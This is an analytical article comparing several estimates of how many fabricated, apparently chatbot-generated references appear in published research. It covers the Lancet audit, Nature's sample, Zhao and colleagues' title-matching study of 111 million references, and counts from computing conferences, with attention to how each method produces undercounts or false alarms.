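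The validation did not measure recall, the share of all fabricated references that the software caught. Measuring it would have required checking references the software had passed, and fabricated references are very rare. Even if there were ten times as many as the audit found, a reviewer would have to look up about 2,400 randomly chosen references to expect to find one.

Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which produces systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter lacked "considerable details about the methods". Those details are especially important for the filters, because a strict filter can improve precision while discarding real cases along with false alarms.

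### Why the audit's rate is so much lower than *Nature*'s

At the audit's 2025 rate, *Nature*'s sample of about 4,100 publications would have contained about nine affected ones, but the reporters confirmed 65, which is too large a difference to be chance. False alarms in the audit can't explain it either, since removing them would lower the audit's rate further. Topaz calls his team's result "the lower bound of true prevalence", according to The Slop News.

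The most likely reason for the sevenfold gap is that the audit checked only references with a PMID, which left out about 28.5 million. If these were fabricated at the same rate as the rest, including them would have added only 29% to the total. To close the gap, about one in 1,100 of them would have to be fabricated, roughly 21 times the rate among the references the team checked.

A difference that large is plausible because a work that doesn't exist has no PMID of its own. The Retraction Watch commenter who found the references to J. Doe and J. Smith argued that few journals ask authors for PMIDs, so publishers or the archive must usually add them with matching software. Descriptions of such software support the idea. Inera says its reference-editing program, Edifix, uses "fuzzy matching" for journal articles and can find a PMID only if PubMed indexes the work. NLM, the American library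 that runs PubMed and the archive, said in 2005 that an article's linked references might omit items that weren't in PubMed or that it couldn't match accurately.

The audit would therefore usually include an invented reference only if the author had supplied another paper's PMID, perhaps from a chatbot, or if the software had attached one by mistake. Topaz and colleagues describe the references they flagged as invented titles and authors "paired with identifiers that resolve to unrelated papers".

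The Lancet audit would probably have missed the reference to Schleider, Abel and Weisz that *Nature* printed as an example of an AI invention. The reference has no PMID and its DOI leads nowhere, so the audit would have excluded it at the start. The audit could have caught it if matching software had linked it to one of Schleider's real papers, because the titles would not have matched and the search would have found nothing. Morley's example about thyroid nodules was more likely to be caught, because its DOI leads to a real article in a medical journal and software could have used that DOI to find a PMID.

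Experiments with chatbots give mixed evidence on how many made-up references have a working identifier. In the test by Linardon and colleagues, most of GPT-4o's made-up references had one. *Severity Stratification Changes What Hallucination Rates Mean* tested five models on orthodontic questions. In 69 of the answers that included citations, the researchers could not verify any of them, and all 143 DOIs in those answers were dead. Neither experiment gives the share of made-up references that lacked a PMID.

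Zhao and colleagues provide better evidence because they looked up titles in the same archive without requiring an identifier. They estimated that PubMed Central gained 8,140 hallucinated references in August 2025, twice as many as the Lancet audit found in more than three years. At the audit's rate for late 2025, a month's papers would contain about 340. The larger figure is a statistical estimate based on a tenth of the archive's papers, and nobody confirmed each reference by hand. Still, it would have to be more than 20 times too high to match the audit's rate.

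Zhao and colleagues also found that the share of PubMed Central papers with a few unmatched references (up to 10% of the list) had risen by 1.4 percentage points. This is only loosely comparable with *Nature*'s 1.59%, because some unmatched references are genuine, but it suggests that biomedical papers can have a rate near *Nature*'s when the search doesn't depend on PMIDs. The comparison is strong evidence that the Lancet audit missed most cases, but weaker evidence that missing PMIDs were the reason, because the two audits also used different filters.

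#### Google Scholar, fields and publishers

Kathryn Weber-Boer of Digital Science says Google Scholar is another source of undercounting, because the audit would have accepted any nonexistent work listed there, such as the one with 43 citations that Tay discusses.

This may matter less than the number of phantom records suggests, because most invented references seem to be new. In the later experiment by Topaz and colleagues, 50 of the passages were originally published with a fabricated reference, and the models' suggestions rarely resembled it (the titles had an average similarity of 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1). But Google Scholar can create a record for a new fabricated reference from the paper that cites it. If the audit accepted such records, it could have counted a fabricated reference as real only because a paper had cited it.

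The number of references this affected is unknown. It is unlikely to be the main explanation, because Zhao and colleagues also checked references on Google Scholar and accepted a title if several papers had cited it, and their number was still far higher.

Differences between fields could explain part of the gap, since *Nature*'s sample wasn't limited to biomedicine and some other fields seem to have higher rates. But the differences would have to be very large to explain all of it. If biomedicine made up a third of *Nature*'s sample and had a true rate of 0.22%, the other fields would need an average rate of about 2.3%, ten times the biomedical rate. Zhao and colleagues estimated that the share of hallucinated references on arXiv, which covers computing, physics and mathematics, was only about 1.4 times the share in PubMed Central. They estimated that the share on SSRN, which covers the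 social sciences, law and the humanities, was about seven times as high as in PubMed Central, but SSRN papers are preprints, which may not have been peer reviewed.

The mix of publishers probably had the opposite effect. Topaz says fabricated references are concentrated among large open-access publishers. If so, the audit should have found a higher rate than *Nature* did, because it covered only open-access papers, whereas the five publishers in *Nature*'s analysis also sell subscriptions.

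A direct comparison is possible in principle. *Nature*'s sample came partly from Europe PMC, which overlaps with PubMed Central, so some of the 65 publications may have been among the 2.47 million that Topaz's team examined. For any that were, the team's records would show whether the invalid reference lacked a PMID, was filtered out or turned up in Google Scholar.

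## The audit of 111 million references and the counts in computing proceedings

Zhao and colleagues searched for references by title, which avoids the Lancet team's dependence on PubMed identifiers. They posted their preprint on 8 May 2026, the day after the Lancet letter appeared. They checked 111 million references, most of them genuine, from 2.5 million papers. The similar figure of 111,000, sometimes given for *Nature*'s estimate, is the number of publications with at least one invalid reference.

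The papers came from PubMed Central and the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN. From PubMed Central, the team took a random tenth of the open-access papers published since 2020, excluding preprints. Zhao, Wang and colleagues explain in *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild* that SSRN offers no bulk download, so they used reference lists from Crossref. These were available for only 57% of SSRN's registered manuscripts.

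### How the team matched titles

The team excluded references without a title, which made up 18.2% of the total, or about 20 million. The rest went through up to three steps:

1. Software searched for the title in a combined copy of two open catalogues, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, and retrieved the 20 closest records. It accepted a record if the two titles differed by at most three single-character changes, if the longer title began or ended with the shorter one, or if the differences came to no more than 10% of the titles' combined length.
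2. If nothing matched, the language model GPT-4o-mini judged whether the reference was to a scholarly work. The team dropped news articles, theses, reports and datasets. The model also extracted the title again, in case the software had mistaken a journal's name for it, and the team repeated the search.
3. The team looked up the remaining 1.54% of references in Google Scholar. They accepted a reference if Google Scholar had a record of the paper itself, a citation-only record with at least three citations, or at least three records containing the exact title.

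The requirement of three citations or records keeps an invented reference from passing merely because Google Scholar has indexed the paper that cites it. It doesn't catch older invented references that many papers have copied, such as the nonexistent work with 43 citations. The rule about shorter titles helps match references that omit a subtitle, and would have matched the dental paper's reference to Cabanac's preprint.

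The software compares only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes this check. In that respect, the method is close to *Nature*'s definition of an invalid reference.

### Subtracting the rate from before ChatGPT

Even before ChatGPT, a small and fairly steady share of references had no match. Some were to real works missing from the catalogues, and others were to articles in languages other than English whose titles the citing authors had translated. Zhao and colleagues therefore estimated how much the unmatched share had risen since November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and attributed only the increase to language models. Their regression is:

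U = α + εₜ + γᵥ + η

U is 1 if a reference has no match and 0 if it has one. The constant α sets the baseline, and γᵥ allows for the fact that references to some journals are always harder to match. The remaining random variation is η. The term that matters is εₜ, the change in the unmatched share between November 2022 and month t. Multiplying it by Rₜ, the number of references in that month, gives the number of hallucinated references:

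Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ

For PubMed Central, for example, the Lancet audit's figures imply about 66,000 open-access papers a month, and the papers in Zhao's sample averaged 51 references. That makes 3.4 million references a month, of which about 3.1 million had a title that software could read directly. If the share of these with no match rose from 0.08% in November 2022 to 0.34% in August 2025, the increase of 0.26 percentage points would amount to about 8,100 references, close to the team's own estimate of 8,140 for August 2025. The 0.08% and 0.34% are illustrative, though they fall within the range that the team charted.

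In this example, 76% of the unmatched references (0.26 of the 0.34) would be hallucinated. To test such percentages, the team drew 100 unmatched references from the third quarter of 2025 from each collection, and eight students searched the internet for them without using language models. In all four collections, the expected percentage fell within the 95% confidence interval of the students' result. This supports the estimates but is not a precise test, since finding 76 hallucinated references in a sample of 100 would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 67% to 83%.

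The subtraction also depends on other causes staying constant. If paper mills began inventing more references without AI, the method would attribute the increase to AI. The same could happen if the newest papers cited more works that the catalogues hadn't yet indexed, although the Google Scholar search should catch many of those. But the method also removes any nonexistent references that people were already producing in 2022, while *Nature*'s count includes them.

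### The total and the rates by repository

The team estimated that papers from 2025 in the four collections contained 146,932 hallucinated references. This total includes the last months of the year, which the team had to project by fitting an exponential curve to the monthly numbers. If the data stopped in August, as bioRxiv's did, the projected months probably account for more than a third of the total, because the curve was still rising.

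The rates below are approximate. The PubMed Central rate comes from the calculation above. The arXiv and SSRN rates are based on the team's finding that they were about 1.4 and seven times the PubMed Central rate, respectively. The bioRxiv rate is a rough reading of the team's charts.

| Repository | References in the dataset | Approximate share hallucinated by mid-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 44.1 million | 0.4% |
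| bioRxiv | 21.2 million | 0.2% |
| SSRN | 26.8 million | 2% |
| PubMed Central (one-tenth sample) | 19.2 million | 0.3% |

When Zhao and colleagues kept only the social-science papers on SSRN, they found a similar rise. This suggests that the server's high rate is not due only to the many manuscripts it has recently taken in from other fields, including some through a partnership with *The Lancet*.

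### From preprint to journal

The team used bioRxiv preprints to find that 85.3% of hallucinated references remain when a preprint is published in a journal. Of the 261,928 preprints, 9,245 had at least one unmatched reference. Journals or conferences had published 3,992 of these by December 2025, and 2,241 were available in the open-access part of PubMed Central. The team compared the reference lists of the preprints and their published versions by title.

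They couldn't just count the unmatched references that remained, because some were to real but obscure works that nobody had reason to delete. Instead, they used the rise in unmatched references since 2022 to estimate how many hallucinated references remained.

The figure covers only preprints that were eventually published, so it leaves out any manuscript that a journal rejected over its references and no other journal later accepted. It also doesn't show who removed the other 14.7%. A copy editor may have queried them, or the authors may have cut the passage for unrelated reasons.

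### Why references can't be compared directly with publications

The 146,932 can't be set beside *Nature*'s 110,000, because one is a number of references and the other a number of publications. Converting between them requires the average number of hallucinated references in an affected paper:

affected papers = hallucinated references ÷ average number per affected paper

Zhao and colleagues don't give that average in their account of the method, but other counts give possible values. One comes from *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), which analyzes GPTZero's results for NeurIPS 2025. The last column of the table below shows 146,932 divided by each average.

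| Source of the average | Bad references | Affected papers | Average per affected paper | Affected papers implied by 146,932 references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 739 | 604 | 1.2 | 120,000 |
| The Lancet audit | 4,046 | 2,810 | 1.4 | 102,000 |
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | 100 | 53 | 1.9 | 78,000 |
| Denny and colleagues | 30 | 14 | 2.1 | 69,000 |
| Bienz and colleagues | 38 | 13 | 2.9 | 50,000 |

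These results don't confirm *Nature*'s estimate, though some are close to 110,000. The four collections hold far fewer papers from 2025 than *Nature*'s 7 million publications, and many of them are preprints, which *Nature* didn't count. Zhao's total can also include both the preprint and the journal version of the same paper.

Averages borrowed from the hand-checked counts may also be badly wrong. The estimate for PubMed Central in August 2025 works out to about 12 hallucinated references per 100 papers. If affected papers contained an average of 1.4 each, nearly 9% of biomedical papers would be affected. With an average of 2.9, the share would be about 4%, still well over twice *Nature*'s rate. Either many more papers are affected than the hand-checked counts suggest, affected papers contain more hallucinated references than those counts found, or part of the rise in unmatched references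 has another cause.

The 1.4-point rise in the share of PubMed Central papers with up to 10% of their references unmatched doesn't settle this. In a list of 51 references, 10% is about five, so the 1.4 additional papers per 100 could contain at most about seven of the 12. The rest would have to be in papers with longer reference lists or a larger share of unmatched references, unless the 1.4-point rise covers an earlier or longer period than August 2025.

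*Nature*'s estimate is easier to convert into a minimum number of invalid references. Each affected publication has at least one, so 111,000 publications contain at least 111,000. A better figure would require the number of invalid references in each of the 65 publications, which Naddaf and Quill don't report.

### What a sample from before ChatGPT would have added

*Nature* could have made a similar subtraction with a comparison sample from before ChatGPT. If Grounded AI had also drawn 4,100 publications from 2021 and the reporters had checked the top 100, they could have subtracted the 2021 count from the 65 to estimate the increase since ChatGPT.

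If the 2021 sample contained five cases, the increase would be 60, equivalent to about 102,000 of the 7 million publications. Sampling error alone would give a range of roughly 74,000 to 130,000. Xu and colleagues found an average rate of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024, which would produce 36 cases in the sample. The increase would then be only 29, equivalent to about 50,000 publications, with a range of roughly 16,000 to 83,000. *Nature*'s total of invalid references would be the same with either baseline, but AI's likely share of it would be very different.

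The second sample would also have reduced the effect of mistakes in the check. If the reporters sometimes failed to find real articles in obscure journals, they would probably have done so for both years, and the subtraction would have removed most of the error. But they would have had to check another 100 publications by hand.

Because the risk score favours errors typical of AI, it might have ranked affected publications from 2021 too low, which would have made the increase look larger than it was. Also checking a random sample of publications from each year would have shown whether this happened, although the sample would need to be large because there are so few cases. Zhao's team avoided this problem by applying the same title search to every reference. Their monthly data from 2020 onwards also show that the unmatched share was fairly stable before ChatGPT, which data from a single earlier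 year couldn't have shown.

### Counts that checked whole proceedings

Computing researchers have produced most of the other counts. Their conferences publish full papers in proceedings, so a small team can screen every paper from a conference and check the suspicious references by hand.

Sakai and colleagues checked references in two years of papers from three language technology conferences, ACL, NAACL and EMNLP. They extracted 741,656 references but screened only those that mentioned one of these conferences or arXiv, which they could look up in nearly complete databases. A title search left 4,104 references to check manually. They called a reference hallucinated if they couldn't find the work, or if the closest real paper differed in at least two important details, such as the authors and the venue.

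They found 20 affected papers among 7,236 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 among 10,606 from 2025 (2.59%). The rate also rose during 2025, from 1.81% at NAACL in the spring to 1.91% at ACL and 3.70% at EMNLP in the autumn. Workshops had higher rates than the main conferences, but even EMNLP's main conference reached 3.32%. The true rates were probably higher, because the screening ignored references to most journals and books.

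Bienz and colleagues chose their four supercomputing conferences because they knew them as authors or committee members. Their software accepted only exact title matches in six databases, which typically left five to ten references per paper to check by hand. In the 2025 proceedings, 13 of 353 papers (3.7%) had at least one reference that they called mysterious. The share ranged from under 2% to nearly 6% by conference. The counts are small, so the 95% interval for the combined rate runs from 2.2% to 6.2%. A single paper, in which more than half of the references were mysterious, also strongly affects the average number of bad references per affected paper.

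One of their cases could have passed as genuine under *Nature*'s flowchart, because a web search would have found an article with the cited title. The article wasn't in the proceedings that the reference named, but it was on ResearchGate, a site where anyone can upload a paper. It had empty figures and bulleted lists instead of paragraphs, and someone had uploaded it on the submission deadline of the conference that published the citing paper. The same profile later added 40 similar papers.

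The lowest coverage was in computing education. Denny and colleagues started with 113,588 references from 5,225 publications since 2021 and matched 39,620 of them to records in the digital library of the ACM, a computing society. Of the remaining 73,968, they investigated only the 904 that appeared to cite a computing-education venue, so they would have missed an invented article in a psychology journal.

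They still confirmed 30 hallucinated references in 14 papers, half of them published in 2025 and half in early 2026. At the field's largest conference, the SIGCSE Technical Symposium, the number rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026, when 2.3% of the papers contained at least one. Seven of the remaining ten references were in a single paper at a British conference.

In *Phantom References*, Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem (2026) report the highest rate. They screened papers from three machine-learning conferences and the computer-security conference USENIX Security, and estimate that about one in twenty of the 2025 papers at NeurIPS and USENIX Security had at least two hallucinated references. The share would be higher if it included papers with only one. They count a reference as hallucinated if the work doesn't exist or if the work is real but the author list is badly wrong. Their software,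 RefChecker, searches the web for references it can't resolve. A free tool of the same name, probably a version of it, flagged half of the sound references in the July 2026 comparison of detection tools, so some of the cases may be false alarms.

### Whether computing is hit harder

The argument that *Nature*'s estimate is too low relies partly on the idea that computer science "might be more affected than other fields". Most of the conference counts are above *Nature*'s 1.59%, which at first seems to support this idea.

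| Source | Papers | Share with a bad reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* | NeurIPS 2025 | 1.1% |
| Xu and colleagues | Machine learning and security, 2025 | 1.6% |
| Denny and colleagues | SIGCSE Technical Symposium 2026 | 2.3% |
| Sakai and colleagues | Language technology, 2025 | 2.6% |
| Bienz and colleagues | Supercomputing, 2025 | 3.7% |
| Russinovich and colleagues | NeurIPS and USENIX Security 2025 | About 5%, counting only papers with two or more |

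But the comparison is weak because the counts used such different methods. The table has two estimates of the share of NeurIPS 2025 papers with invalid references. GPTZero's scan of 4,841 papers gives 1.1%, whereas Russinovich's team put the share at about 5%, even after excluding papers with only one invalid reference. These estimates for the same conference are about four percentage points apart, so a difference of one or two points between computing and all other fields could easily come from the method.

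The conference teams also checked more of the suspicious papers than *Nature*'s reporters did. If Sakai's team had checked only the same share of the most suspicious papers as *Nature*, they would have found about 46% of their cases and a 2025 rate of about 1.2%, lower than *Nature*'s result. Xu's team, whose title-only rule is among the closest to *Nature*'s definition, found almost the same rate as *Nature* despite checking every flagged reference.

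Timing may explain some of the remaining difference. The rate at the language-technology conferences doubled between the spring and autumn of 2025. Conferences often publish papers within months of submission, but a journal article published that autumn may have reached the editors much earlier, when fewer authors were taking references from chatbots. Researchers may also have studied their own conferences because they had already noticed invented references there.

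Zhao's audit is better evidence because it applied one method to several fields. It found high rates outside computer science too. The rate for SSRN's mostly unreviewed manuscripts was about five times the rate for arXiv. Computing therefore probably has a higher rate than the natural sciences on average, though perhaps not higher than economics or law.

*Nature*'s own sample is too small to help much, even with a breakdown by field. If 5% of its publications were in computing, there would be about 205 of them. About three would have an invalid reference at the average rate and about five at Sakai's rate, a difference that chance could easily produce.
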